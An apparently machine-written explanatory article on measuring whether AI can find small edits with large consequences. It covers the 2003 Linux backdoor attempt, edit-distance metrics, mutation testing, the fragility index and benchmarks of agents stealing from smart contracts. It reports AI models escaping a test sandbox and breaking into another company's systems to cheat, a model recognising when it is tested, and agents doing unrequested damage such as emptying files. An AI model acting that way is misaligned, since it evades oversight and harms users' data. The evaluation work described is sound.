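# Testing whether AI can find small edits with large consequences

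## What a small edit with a large consequence is, and how dangerous abilities are tested

A high-leverage edit is a change that is small by some stated measure but has a large effect on what a document or system does. One word can reverse the meaning of a contract clause, and one line in a patient's record can change a treatment. People have long made such changes, by accident and on purpose. The newer questions are how good AI systems are at finding them, and whether developers and governments should measure that skill when they test for dangerous abilities.

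In a well-documented case from November 2003, somebody tried to secretly change the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's developers kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper. Some programmers disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also published a duplicate in an older system, CVS. The intruder broke into the server that held the duplicate and added two lines to `wait4`, a function that lets one program pause until another has finished.

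Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that an expert reading quickly would have taken the two lines for routine error checking. They appeared to check whether a program had called the `wait4` function with a forbidden combination of options, and whether the user was "root", the account that may do anything on the machine. In the C programming language, two equals signs compare values and a single one assigns a value. The new code had one where a reader would expect two, so it made the user root instead of checking whether they were. Any program that called `wait4` with that combination of options would have gained complete control of the computer.

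An automated check caught it. Every night BitMover compared checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) of the public duplicate with those of its own internal copy, and on 5 November one file did not match. In the file's log, the three newest entries lacked the pointer that tied every genuine change to its record in BitKeeper. BitMover's founder, Larry McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, reported this to the kernel mailing list as an annoyance and "not a big deal". He had already repaired the file, but another developer was curious and asked to see the two lines that had been added. Twenty-five minutes after McVoy posted them, a programmer, Chad Kitching, asked whether they were an attempt at a backdoor, meaning a hidden change that takes effect only when a particular trigger appears. McVoy replied that he had missed that.

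### Edit size, consequence and detectability

The size of an edit is how much somebody changed, counted in characters, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), lines or clauses. The file altered in the 2003 edit differed from the original by two lines, but the edit was only one character different from the harmless check it resembled. Both counts are right, so a claim that an edit is "small" needs a unit and a starting point for the comparison.

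Consequence is the difference the edit makes in the world or in a stated test. In a test, the consequence here was about as bad as it could be for a single machine, because an ordinary user could become root. In the world there was no consequence, because the altered code was never released, according to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, an entry in a public register of security flaws. Developers agreed on what the edit did but disagreed about how close it came to being released. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, wrote in the mailing-list thread that there was no route from the CVS duplicate into a release, because the people whose work he merged did not use the duplicate. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, thought that a company packaging its own version of Linux might have built from the duplicate. McVoy worried that a CVS user could have sent in a patch containing the bad lines.

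Detectability is how likely a given reviewer or check is to notice the edit, so it varies with who or what is checking. The checksum comparison was almost bound to flag the file. Kitching saw the significance of the change, which McVoy had missed when he read the same lines. A reviewer can also notice a fault without recognising an attack. The security consultant Ryan Russell told Poulsen (2003), in *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks*, that the change was "indistinguishable from an accidental bug", so a reviewer could have found and corrected it without suspecting an attack.

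None of these quantities determines the others. Besides the entry that added two lines, the file's log shows one that removed 58 lines and another that put 58 back. McVoy's comparison of the good and bad files turned up only the two-line addition, so the other 116 lines of change apparently cancelled out. Anyone who ranked the entries by length would have looked at the wrong ones first. The checksum would have flagged a corrected spelling in a comment in the same way, because a checksum shows only that a file differs, not whether the difference matters.

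They can still be linked in practice. McVoy told Poulsen that the backdoor would not have lasted long in use, because once people started gaining root with it, somebody would have figured out why. A large consequence tends to reveal an edit eventually, though usually after the damage is done.

### Locating, making and noticing

Besides writing C, the intruder had to find a combination of options that a program could pass without causing an error but that programs do not normally use. McVoy thought there was "not a chance" that someone without knowledge of the kernel had managed it. This skill is locating, which means finding the point in a long document or program where a small change matters most. Making is writing the change so that it works and has the intended effect. Noticing is spotting a change that someone else has made, as Kitching did.

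A person can easily be good at spotting errors without knowing which details matter most, or the reverse, though people tend to call both "attention to detail". A proofreader can catch a wrong figure in a contract without knowing which figure, if wrong, would cost the client most, and a lawyer who knows exactly which clause the deal depends on may still miss a typing error in it.

Most published tests measure noticing, probably because it is convenient to test. Testers put an error (a seeded flaw) into a correct document or program, so they know the right answer before the model starts. They can then count recall, the share of the real flaws that the model finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are real. They also mix in unaltered items, known as clean controls, to measure how often the model raises a false alarm. This design is sound for measuring noticing, but the testers locate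 the place for each edit and make the edit themselves, so even a perfect score is only indirect evidence that the model could do either.

How a harmful edit can be noticed also depends on whether anyone expected a change. A colleague and an AI agent writing a patch both have permission to change the text, so their edits are authorised and a reviewer has to judge whether each one is good. Tampering with a finished record is unauthorised, so any difference from the original is evidence of it. The 2003 edit was also unauthorised, so a checksum and a missing approval record were enough to reveal it without anyone understanding the code.

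Those defences do very little against a bad edit that arrives through the proper channel. Ts'o warned in the same thread of a subtle patch presented as a bug fix that actually opens a security hole. He and McVoy both wanted digital signatures on every change, but signatures help prove who sent a patch and don't help anyone judge what it does. For patches sent by email, Torvalds answered that changes to core files would be read through and would need an explanation, so the safeguard was the reader's skill and patience. An AI agent with permission to edit is in the same position as a colleague who submits changes through the proper channel, so how detectable its edits are depends mostly on the quality of review.

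### What a dangerous-capability evaluation asks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on what a model enables a particular actor to do, where the actor may be the model itself. Under its definition, even an impressive skill counts as dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The primer describes expertise, money, access and tools as the means by which an actor could cause harm, and the evaluator's job is to find out which of these the actor lacks and the model supplies.

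The Linux case fits this picture well. The intruder needed a way into the server and an expert's knowledge of the kernel. A model good at locating such edits would have supplied the knowledge, but the intruder would still have had to break in. An employee who already has permission to change the code lacks only the knowledge. A model with the same test score is therefore more dangerous in the employee's hands than in the intruder's, so anyone designing a test of high-leverage edits would have to state which kind of attacker they are considering.

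Capability is separate from propensity, which is how often a system does a harmful thing when it has the chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which credits the separation to work by Shevlane and colleagues in 2023, notes that success at a task is little evidence of when a system will attempt it. If a model obediently helps a malicious user, the harm requires only capability, but an agent that tampers with files unasked must also have the propensity to do so. A system can have both. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

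Propensity is arguably the harder of the two to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives an example from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. Apollo found that Claude 4.6 so often remarked on being tested that the tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

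Developers use thresholds to tie decisions to capability results. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, defines a capability threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. It lists twelve developers that have published such policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing.

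"Could not rule out" is careful wording, because a success in a test proves that the model can do the thing, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked badly. The *Singapore Consensus* treats the worst behaviour found in an assessment as a lower bound on the worst possible, and holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

So testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, keeping the best of several attempts, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance by as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would. A skilled attacker would use them, so a test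 that leaves them out underestimates what that attacker could get from the model.

The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate each new generation's abilities by more than the previous one's. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports the institute's findings that success on software tasks rose by about 25 percent as the budget went from one million to ten million tokens, while scores on a medical benchmark levelled off within the standard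 budget. The institute's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

If that explanation holds, large budgets should raise scores on high-leverage code edits more than on legal ones. An agent can run a program to see what a changed line does, whereas the real feedback on a changed contract clause may come from a court years later. A low score on either kind of edit would mean little unless the testers reported the budget with it.

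### Whether any published test covers the whole skill

No published evaluation appears to test whether an AI can both find the place where a small edit would have the largest consequence and make that edit, and to score the edit's size, consequence and detectability. This is hard to confirm, because such a test could exist under another name or remain unpublished inside a company. The closest published design is a study built on legal puzzles.

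Two software benchmarks cover parts of the skill, both with authorised edits. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can make code changes that real users requested. The users' instructions are informal and often vague, which makes the edits harder to make, but most users highlight the code they want changed, so they have already done much of the work of finding where to edit.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) comes closer to testing this ability. The researchers plant one small bug in a working program, ask a model to repair it, and compare the size of the model's patch with that of the smallest known repair. A model can pass all the functional tests and still score badly if it rewrites far more than the bug required. To score well, it has to find the one place that matters and change little else, which is a high-leverage edit that fixes a program rather than breaking it. But the researchers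 chose the place when they planted the bug, and the repair either works or it doesn't, so the score doesn't measure whether a model can tell which line of a working program has the most depending on it.

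## How the size of an edit is measured

The usual measure of an edit's size is Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965. It is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "The meeting is on Monday" to "The meeting is on Sunday" takes two substitutions, so the distance is 2. Changing "Monday" to "Wednesday" instead gives a distance of 5, although few people would call that a bigger change.

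If the symbols are words, the difference disappears, since each edit replaces one word with another. The problem is worse in code because programmers can give variables names of any length, so replacing a long name counts as a bigger edit in characters than replacing a short one. Researchers therefore often count tokens, which here means units of the programming language (keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks), not the word fragments that language models read. In C the single and the double equals sign are different tokens, so the 2003 Linux edit was one token away from the harmless check, as well as one character.

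Two changed characters are a twelfth of the sentence about the meeting but a negligible part of a novel. To allow for this, researchers often normalise the distance by dividing it by the length of the text. Unchanged text can then obscure the edit. *Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) scored model-written code edits by how closely the results resembled a reference answer, and checked the scores against whether the code passed its tests. Adding the same long stretch of random text to the start of every version of a program lowered the correlation with test results from about 0.51 to about 0.40 for normalised edit distance, though the edits had not changed. The paper proposes removing the text that all the versions share before comparing them. For high-leverage edits, the simplest precaution is to report the raw count as well, because normalising makes a one-word change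 look smaller in a longer contract.

### How much models change when they repair code

In *When Models Edit Too Much* (September 2026), Tongyao Zhu, Wei Hern Lim and Min-Yen Kan of the National University of Singapore measured repairs in tokens. They took short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks with correct solutions and tests. They damaged each function with one or two changes from a fixed list, such as swapping one comparison operator for another, and kept only the functions that then failed their tests. This left 400 damaged functions, each with a known repair that undoes only the damage. Of these repairs, 50.2 percent change a single token and 91.8 percent change at most two.

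The score is the excess edit distance:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the damaged program, G is the known repair and M is the model's version. The function d is the token distance between two programs, divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. Suppose one token is wrong in a program of 110 tokens, about the average length in the study. The known repair has a distance of 1/110, or 0.009. A model that fixes the token and renames a variable in eleven places has changed 12 tokens, so its distance is 12/110, or 0.109, and its excess is 0.100. A model that fixes the token and adds 60 tokens of extra checks has a distance of 61/170, or 0.359, and an excess of 0.350. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than it had to.

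The researchers ran 50 model configurations twice, once with a plain request to fix the function and once with the added words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Among repairs that passed the tests, the average excess was 0.195 with the plain request. On a 110-token program whose length stays the same, that is about 21 unnecessary token changes. In one case, the bug needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed all the tests. With the added words, the average fell to 0.131 and the share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points.

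Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably make edits smaller. In one family of models, the average excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 for the 32-billion one. Under the plain request, reasoning before answering slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but under the request to preserve code, it made DeepSeek V3.2's edits larger.

This looks more like a habit than a limit on ability. When the researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, a limit of three changed lines, its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024 and it repaired about as many functions as before. Training also affects edit size. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) found that when developers reward a model only for correct repairs, its edits grow as training goes on. When Zhu, Lim and Kan rewarded a model for small edits as well as correct ones, its excess on kinds of bug it had not trained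 on was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a model they rewarded only for correctness. The default score therefore measures propensity more than capability, and a tester who wants to know how small an edit a model can make has to ask it for a small edit.

The measure matches what programmers mean by a small change. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess distance in 94.8 percent of cases. The study did not test whether a bad line is easier to detect in a short patch. Having less to read could make the line easier to spot, but it could also make the reviewer less careful.

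Other good repairs can also exist, and some are smaller than the known one. In an audit of 100 working repairs with a high excess, 17 were valid alternative fixes. One of the trained models sometimes found a correct repair that changed fewer tokens than the known one, which gives a negative excess.

Because a short patch can still make code harder to follow, the researchers also report added cognitive complexity. The software company Sonar devised this score, which Campbell explains in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*. It goes up by one for each break in the top-to-bottom flow of the code, such as a loop or an `if`, and by more when one of these sits inside another. Campbell gives two functions that both score 4 on an older measure, based on the number of paths through the code, but score 1 and 7 on the new one. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity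 as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) pooled earlier experiments and found that the score correlates with how long developers take to understand code. In the study of repairs, it matched the three developers' view of which patch was easier to review in only 72.7 percent of cases. It is also of little use for finding high-leverage edits, since swapping one operator for another, such as `=` for `==` in the Linux case, doesn't change the score.

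A low excess shows restraint in repair, not skill at doing harm. The study's own materials suggest that an edit's small size is weak evidence of skill. The seeded flaws came from a fixed list of mechanical changes, most of which altered one or two tokens, and every flaw the researchers kept broke its program. Breaking something with a small edit therefore takes almost no understanding. Understanding is needed to produce a particular effect or an especially large one, and excess distance doesn't measure whether an edit does either.

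### "Surgical" edits to contracts

Lawyers call marking up a draft contract redlining, and the benchmark RedlineBench measures how small a model's redlines are. It was published by the company micro1 and by Crosby, a law firm built around AI. Crosby has a commercial interest in the subject. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) points out that the firm charges fixed fees, so it earns more the more it can automate, and that it employs skilled lawyers to supply the judgment that models lack.

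The benchmark consists of three simulated software deals, each negotiated over four turns. micro1 measures how "surgical" the models' edits are by comparing them with those of attorneys working on the same deals, using the share of edits that are inline and the average length of an edit. An inline edit changes less than 30 percent of a paragraph. Attorneys made 48.6 percent of their edits inline, and the four models between 19.0 and 37.7 percent. Attorneys' edits averaged 101 characters, while the models' averages ranged from 318 for Claude Fable 5 to 518 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figures for Fable 5 come from a single run, and those for the other models from three.

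Both indicators depend on more than how much text changed. The same edit can be inline in a long paragraph and a block edit in a short one. Attorneys also made 3.1 edits per paragraph they touched, while the models made between 1.06 and 1.20. Multiplying edits per paragraph by characters per edit gives roughly 313 characters for attorneys, 382 for Fable 5 and 566 for GPT-5.5, the highest total. The models' edits were three to five times as long as the attorneys', but their totals per paragraph were less than twice as large. Attorneys do change less text, but much of the difference in edit length comes from how changes are divided into edits.

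GPT-5.5 had the best overall score for the quality of its redlines, 50.5 percent, and also the highest share of block edits. So in contracts, as in code, better edits are not necessarily smaller.

RedlineBench also has a result relevant to locating edits, which the code study does not test. In the first turn, a model starts from a clean contract and has to decide for itself what to change. The four models scored between 17.9 and 30.3 percent on that turn, compared with 50 to 59 percent on later turns, when the other side's edits had already shown where the dispute was. Attorneys agreed most about what mattered in the first turn, so differences of taste are unlikely to explain the low scores. micro1 suspects that models rewrite whole blocks because they have not worked out which issues matter, but it calls for more research on this. In mid-2026, these models were bad at identifying what is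 worth bargaining over, which is related to, but not quite the same as, identifying where a small change would have the most effect.

### Where characters and meanings disagree

Suppose a library's rules define "loan period" as 14 days, and fifty other rules use the term. Changing 14 to 21 alters only two characters but changes the effect of all fifty rules. Replacing "loan period" with "loan term" throughout, including in the definition, alters 204 characters without changing what any rule does. Definitions work the same way in contracts, and *ConReader* (2022) found them in 355 of the 510 contracts it used.

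Moving a comma can also change what a sentence means. In "If it rains on Friday, we will meet indoors", Friday's weather is the condition, but in "If it rains, on Friday we will meet indoors", Friday is the day of the meeting. A tool that discards punctuation before comparing words would report no change. The Levenshtein distance is 2, because the measure has no operation for moving text and counts one deletion and one insertion. For the same reason, if an editor moves a paragraph to another page, the edit can count as nearly twice the paragraph's length, even if the order makes no difference. Gruzinov and colleagues argue that a good measure should treat adding a function as the same edit wherever a programmer validly places it in a file.

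The size of an omission is hard to measure because it depends on what the tester compares the text with. Deleting a 300-character sentence from a finished document gives an edit distance of 300, so the edit counts as large even though it leaves nothing on the page for a reader to notice. If the writer never included the sentence, as often happens with a clause missing from a contract, there is no earlier version to measure the distance from. The tester would then need a separate statement of what the document should contain.

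When an edit is split over several files, the fairest measure of its size is probably the total across all the parts that its effect depends on. Each part may be tiny and do nothing alone, so measuring file by file makes the edit look smaller than it is. *When Models Edit Too Much* avoids the issue by keeping every task inside one function, and lists changes across several files among its limitations.

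Counting changed meanings instead of characters would deal with the library's rules and the comma, but someone has to decide what counts as a change in meaning. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, describes a common scheme that first separates edits that preserve meaning from those that change it. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) had crowd workers label 4,018 human edits using a similar scheme, then tested a classifier on the same task. The classifier found 69 percent of the meaning-changing edits, but only 44 percent of the edits it flagged as meaning-changing actually were. Current models would presumably do better.

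The most direct comparison of the two kinds of count comes from medicine. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) examines errors in automatic transcripts of patients' speech. Such transcripts are usually scored by word error rate, which is the Levenshtein distance over words divided by the number of words spoken. Transcribing "is" as "isn't" barely changes this score but reverses the meaning. Two clinicians read 298 faulty transcriptions and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Neither word error rate nor any of the other existing text measures tracked their judgments reliably. Most of these transcriptions were not small edits, though. On average, about half their words were wrong, so the study is better evidence about distance in general than about one-word changes.

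The clinicians also disagreed with each other: their first labels matched in 79 percent of cases, and most disputes were over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. Two people counting characters by the same rule will get the same answer. That is a good reason to keep distance as the measure of an edit's size and to treat changes of meaning as part of its consequence.

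## How the size of a consequence is measured

The best data on the effects of small changes comes from software, where programmers introduce them deliberately and count the results. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a working program and puts one small change in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. It then runs the program's own tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test that passed on the original now fails; otherwise it survives.

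Mutation testing makes small edits to code to check its tests. An edit that the tests don't catch may point to behaviour that nobody is checking. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a function that creates an empty buffer, copies data into it and returns it. Deleting the line that copies the data makes the function useless, but the tests still pass because they run the function without checking what it returns.

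### Failed tests

*Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) reports test results for 407,628 mutants, which are mechanical code changes, in seven Java projects. Of these, 61 percent broke something that a test was checking. Another 20 percent went undetected by tests that ran the changed code, and 19 percent were in code that no test ran.

Some surviving mutants are equivalent mutants, which differ from the original program in text but behave identically, so no test can kill them. No general procedure can determine whether two programs are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) reports that estimates of the equivalent share range from 4 to 39 percent. Kushigian and colleagues judged 1,992 mutants by hand, which took more than 160 hours, and estimated a lower share, with a median of 2.97 percent per project.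 Part of the difference comes from the tools, because some older tools replaced numbers with their absolute values, which changes nothing if the number is never negative.

The result also depends on how equivalence is defined. Kushigian and colleagues count a mutant as equivalent even if it takes ten times as long to give the right answer. That rule is reasonable for checking tests but would be a poor one for a program that controls a car's brakes. People also misjudge equivalence. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, studied a game in which players write mutants and tests against each other. Under 10 percent of the players' mutants were equivalent, but many developers struggled to tell which ones were.

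If only about 3 percent of mutants are equivalent, most of the mutants that no test killed must behave differently from the original in some circumstance. The estimates for the seven projects imply that more than nine in ten of them do.

An edit can change how a program behaves without making it worse. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, and on average 36.8 percent of the changes left all the tests passing. They argue that many of these variants are still correct. For example, a sorting program may sort the left half of a list and then the right half. Swapping those two steps changes the order of the work but not the final list.

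*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives an example of a harmful mutation that survives testing. In a made-up subscription program, a customer with 10 units in a wallet pays 10 for a month's membership. The program cancels the membership if the wallet is below zero. The mutation adds one character, which changes "below zero" to "zero or below", so the customer pays and immediately loses the membership. The test still passes because it checks only that the payment went through and that the wallet is empty.

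Du and colleagues tracked 43,577 mutations in ten projects to see where their effects stopped. Depending on the project, the mutation had altered the program's internal state by the end of the changed function in 64 to 94 percent of the test runs that reached it. Of those alterations, 85 to 93 percent lasted until the test ended. In nine of the projects, the test failed in 60 to 95 percent of the runs with a lasting alteration, but in the tenth it failed in fewer than a third. Most of the effects that the tests missed were still in the program's memory, but no test checked for them.

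Other mutants fail at once. In two of the projects, 28 and 30 percent of the failing runs examined involved an abnormal exit from the changed function, such as an unhandled error. *To Kill a Mutant* (2023) also found that crashes account for a substantial share of kills. A crash and a wrong bank balance that raises no error each count as one failed test, although the crash is much easier to notice.

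The main problem with using failed tests to measure an edit's consequences is that they show only the effects that a check caught. The subscription bug would score zero because it failed no tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan kept only seeded flaws that failed a test, so their study of repairs excludes any flaw whose damage the tests couldn't detect.

The count also depends on what the people who wrote the tests cared about. Petrović and colleagues report that when Google began showing surviving mutants to its developers, the developers judged 85 percent of the mutants unproductive. A typical one changed the starting capacity of a list from 64 to 16, which affects memory use but not the result. Google then wrote filters that raised the useful share from 15 to 89 percent. The filters skip logging statements, among other things, because programmers don't usually test them. Skipping them suits people writing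 tests, but it would be a mistake in a study of consequences, since somebody may rely on the log later.

The tests in research code may not cover choices that can affect a published result. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) altered such choices, including the random seed and the way a program divides its data for training and testing. The projects' own checks caught 2 of the 23 changes. The sample is small, and the study did not measure how much any result changed, so it is evidence only about whether checks detect such changes.

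Researchers also disagree about whether test suites that kill more mutants find more real faults. Kushigian and colleagues cite studies in which the two are correlated. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites work by Papadakis and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation once they controlled for the number of tests.

### A reversed conclusion

The fragility index measures how little of a clinical trial's data would have to change to reverse its conclusion. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*. It is the fewest patients whose outcome would have to change from no event to an event for a statistically significant result to stop being significant. An event is whatever the trial counts, such as a heart attack, and the added events go to the group that had fewer. "Significant" usually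 means that P is below 0.05, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing.

In their example, 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. One patient on the drug has a heart attack, and nine on the placebo do. To apply Fisher's exact test, suppose that the drug does nothing, so that the same ten people would have had heart attacks in either group. The probability that chance alone would put one of them in the drug group and nine in the other is

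C(100,1) × C(100,9) / C(200,10) = 0.00847

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from n. The only more lopsided split in the drug's favour, none and ten, has a probability of 0.00077. Adding the two gives 0.00924, and doubling that to include equally lopsided splits against the drug gives P = 0.0185, which is significant.

Now suppose that one more patient on the drug had a heart attack. The eleven heart attacks are then split two and nine, and the same calculation gives P = 0.058. The result is no longer significant, so the fragility index is 1.

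Very little else has changed. The drug's apparent reduction in heart attacks has gone from 89 percent to 78 percent. The index counts this as a complete reversal because it measures the distance to a conventional threshold. Still, Walsh and colleagues point out that treatment decisions often start from whether doctors believe there is any effect, so crossing the threshold can matter to patients.

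They contrast this with a trial of 4,000 patients per group, with 200 heart attacks on the drug and 250 on the placebo. P is again about 0.02, but by the same method it would take nine extra heart attacks for the result to lose significance. The larger trial is therefore sturdier by number of heart attacks, but more fragile as a share of the group, since nine in 4,000 is only about a quarter of 1%. Edit distance has the same problem when researchers divide it by the length of a document.

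In *Why Even More Clinical Research Studies May Be False*, Shun-Shin and Francis (2013) simulated studies of two identical groups to find how many awkward values a well-meaning doctor would have to "tidy up" before most of the studies showed a significant difference. With 200 patients per group, it was enough to move 5 from each group to the other, remove 9 from each group, or remeasure 19. The doctor had to move 10 percent of the patients with 20 per group, but only 1 percent with 800 per group, because larger studies can detect smaller differences, including false ones.

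Published trials often have low indices. Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials from five leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53 percent of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients had dropped out of contact, that number was larger than the index, so the missing patients could in principle have reversed the result. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, a review of 84 fragility studies, found a typical index of 3 in that field.

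Statisticians have several objections to the fragility index, one being that it adds little to the P-value. The correlation between the two was −0.857 in *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*, a study of 66 trials. Potter (2020), in *Dismantling the Fragility Index*, argues that the index unfairly penalises small trials, which need fewer events to reach the same level of significance, and recommends against using it. *Nonattainability of the Fragility Index* mentions another dispute over whether the altered outcomes should have to be clinically plausible.

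In *Fragility measures for typical cases*, Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) object that the index depends on the most extreme patients. In their simulated trial of 800 people, changing seven outcomes makes a non-significant result significant, but all seven must come from the 15 people (1.9 percent of participants) in the control group who had an event. Their alternative measure is the smallest group size at which more than half of all possible groups of patients contain enough changeable outcomes to reverse the result.

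That seems a fair criticism of the index as a way to judge a trial, but its dependence on extreme patients is useful for studying high-leverage edits, because someone who wanted to reverse the result would choose exactly those patients. The original index describes an editor who knows which patients to change, while the alternative is closer to errors that could affect any patient. The gap between the two numbers roughly indicates how much that knowledge helps. The work on failed tests has no equivalent measure.

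### Money

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In a project with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets a simulated copy of the blockchain as it stood before the theft, and up to an hour to find the flaw and take the money. The score is the amount the agent takes, converted to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

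The usual score would be a success rate, the share of contracts that the agent can steal from. Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure the dollars stolen, because attackers care about how much they can take, not how many bugs they find, and because a success rate counts every theft equally, whatever its size. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also found other places affected by the same flaw.

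In results published in 2025, ten models together robbed 207 of the 405 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of the real thefts may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also counted only the contracts that were robbed in real life after that data ended. The three best models together robbed 19 of those and took up to $4.6 million. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so a current model could probably take much more than these totals.

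A dollar score depends heavily on which contract is attacked. The researchers found no meaningful correlation between the complexity of an attack and its proceeds, which seemed to depend mostly on how much money the contract held. The score also depends on the date. In October 2025 the agents searched 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws and found two. In one, the developers had left out a single keyword that marks a function as read-only, so anyone who called the function gained extra tokens. The omission was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it. In June the contract's text was the same, but the omission would have been worth nearly $19,000 because more money was available to take.

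Dollars measure real-world consequences quite well, but they are a poor measure of skill unless every model faces the same contracts at the same moment, as they do in SCONE-bench. Dollars also work best where a flaw leads directly to theft, whereas someone would have to estimate the dollar cost of a wrong diagnosis or an overturned ruling. The agents in SCONE-bench find and exploit existing flaws, so the benchmark doesn't test their ability to make an edit.

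### Harm that a program can check

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses small programs that each check for one specific harm, instead of relying on prices or opinions. Each of its 150 tasks is an ordinary request to a coding agent, and two hidden checks run when the agent has finished. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and the other checks whether it also did a particular kind of damage, such as deleting an unrelated file or giving everyone access to a private one. In one case, an agent correctly added the contents of one file to another, but then emptied the first file, which the user had not asked it to change.

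Four agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, completed 95 percent of the tasks on average, but only 37 percent without causing the damage. GPT-5.6-Sol did best on the second measure, with 45 percent. A user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have missed the damage.

These rates don't represent everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which some earlier agent had already done the damage and worded them to leave room for it. Human reviewers judged 84 percent of a sample of 25 tasks valid, so perhaps one in six has a faulty check or some other defect. The benchmark also measures agents' propensity to cause harm more than their capability, since nobody asks them to cause it.

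The checks are easy to run and repeat, and unlike failed tests, they measure harm separately from whether it was detected. But each check records only whether a harm occurred, so an emptied scratch file counts the same as a copied password. Chen and colleagues leave weighting by severity for later work.

The obvious way to add weights is to ask experts to rate severity. Ellis and colleagues did this for transcription errors, though their two clinicians sometimes disagreed. Ratings can cover harms that have no price and that no program could check, but they are hard to add up because a scale from "none" to "severe" doesn't specify how many minor harms equal a severe one.

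Harm to people is harder to measure than any of this because other people's decisions come between the edit and the harm. Walsh and colleagues describe a trial of intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks, which found 24 percent fewer deaths. Its fragility index was 1, meaning that one different patient outcome would have made the result statistically non-significant. Three years later, a trial of more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. The index doesn't measure how many patients received magnesium because of the first trial or whether it hurt them, since that depends on what doctors did after the trial.

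### Timing, repair and the worst case

Most of these measures capture only the immediate effect. A test suite shows the state of a program when the test ends, and the fragility index is based on the P-value at the time of analysis. The eventual effect may be far larger or, as with the 2003 Linux edit, may never occur. Testers should therefore report when they stopped looking for effects, just as researchers report how long they followed patients in a trial.

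The size of a consequence also depends on whether the damage can be undone, and undoing an edit does not necessarily undo its effect. If the Linux backdoor had been in use, deleting the two lines would have closed the hole but would not have recovered anything intruders had already copied. With one of the two new flaws from the SCONE-bench project, an anonymous outsider moved the money at risk to safety and returned it to its owners. With the other, the researchers could find no way to contact the developer, and a real attacker took about $1,000 four days after the discovery.

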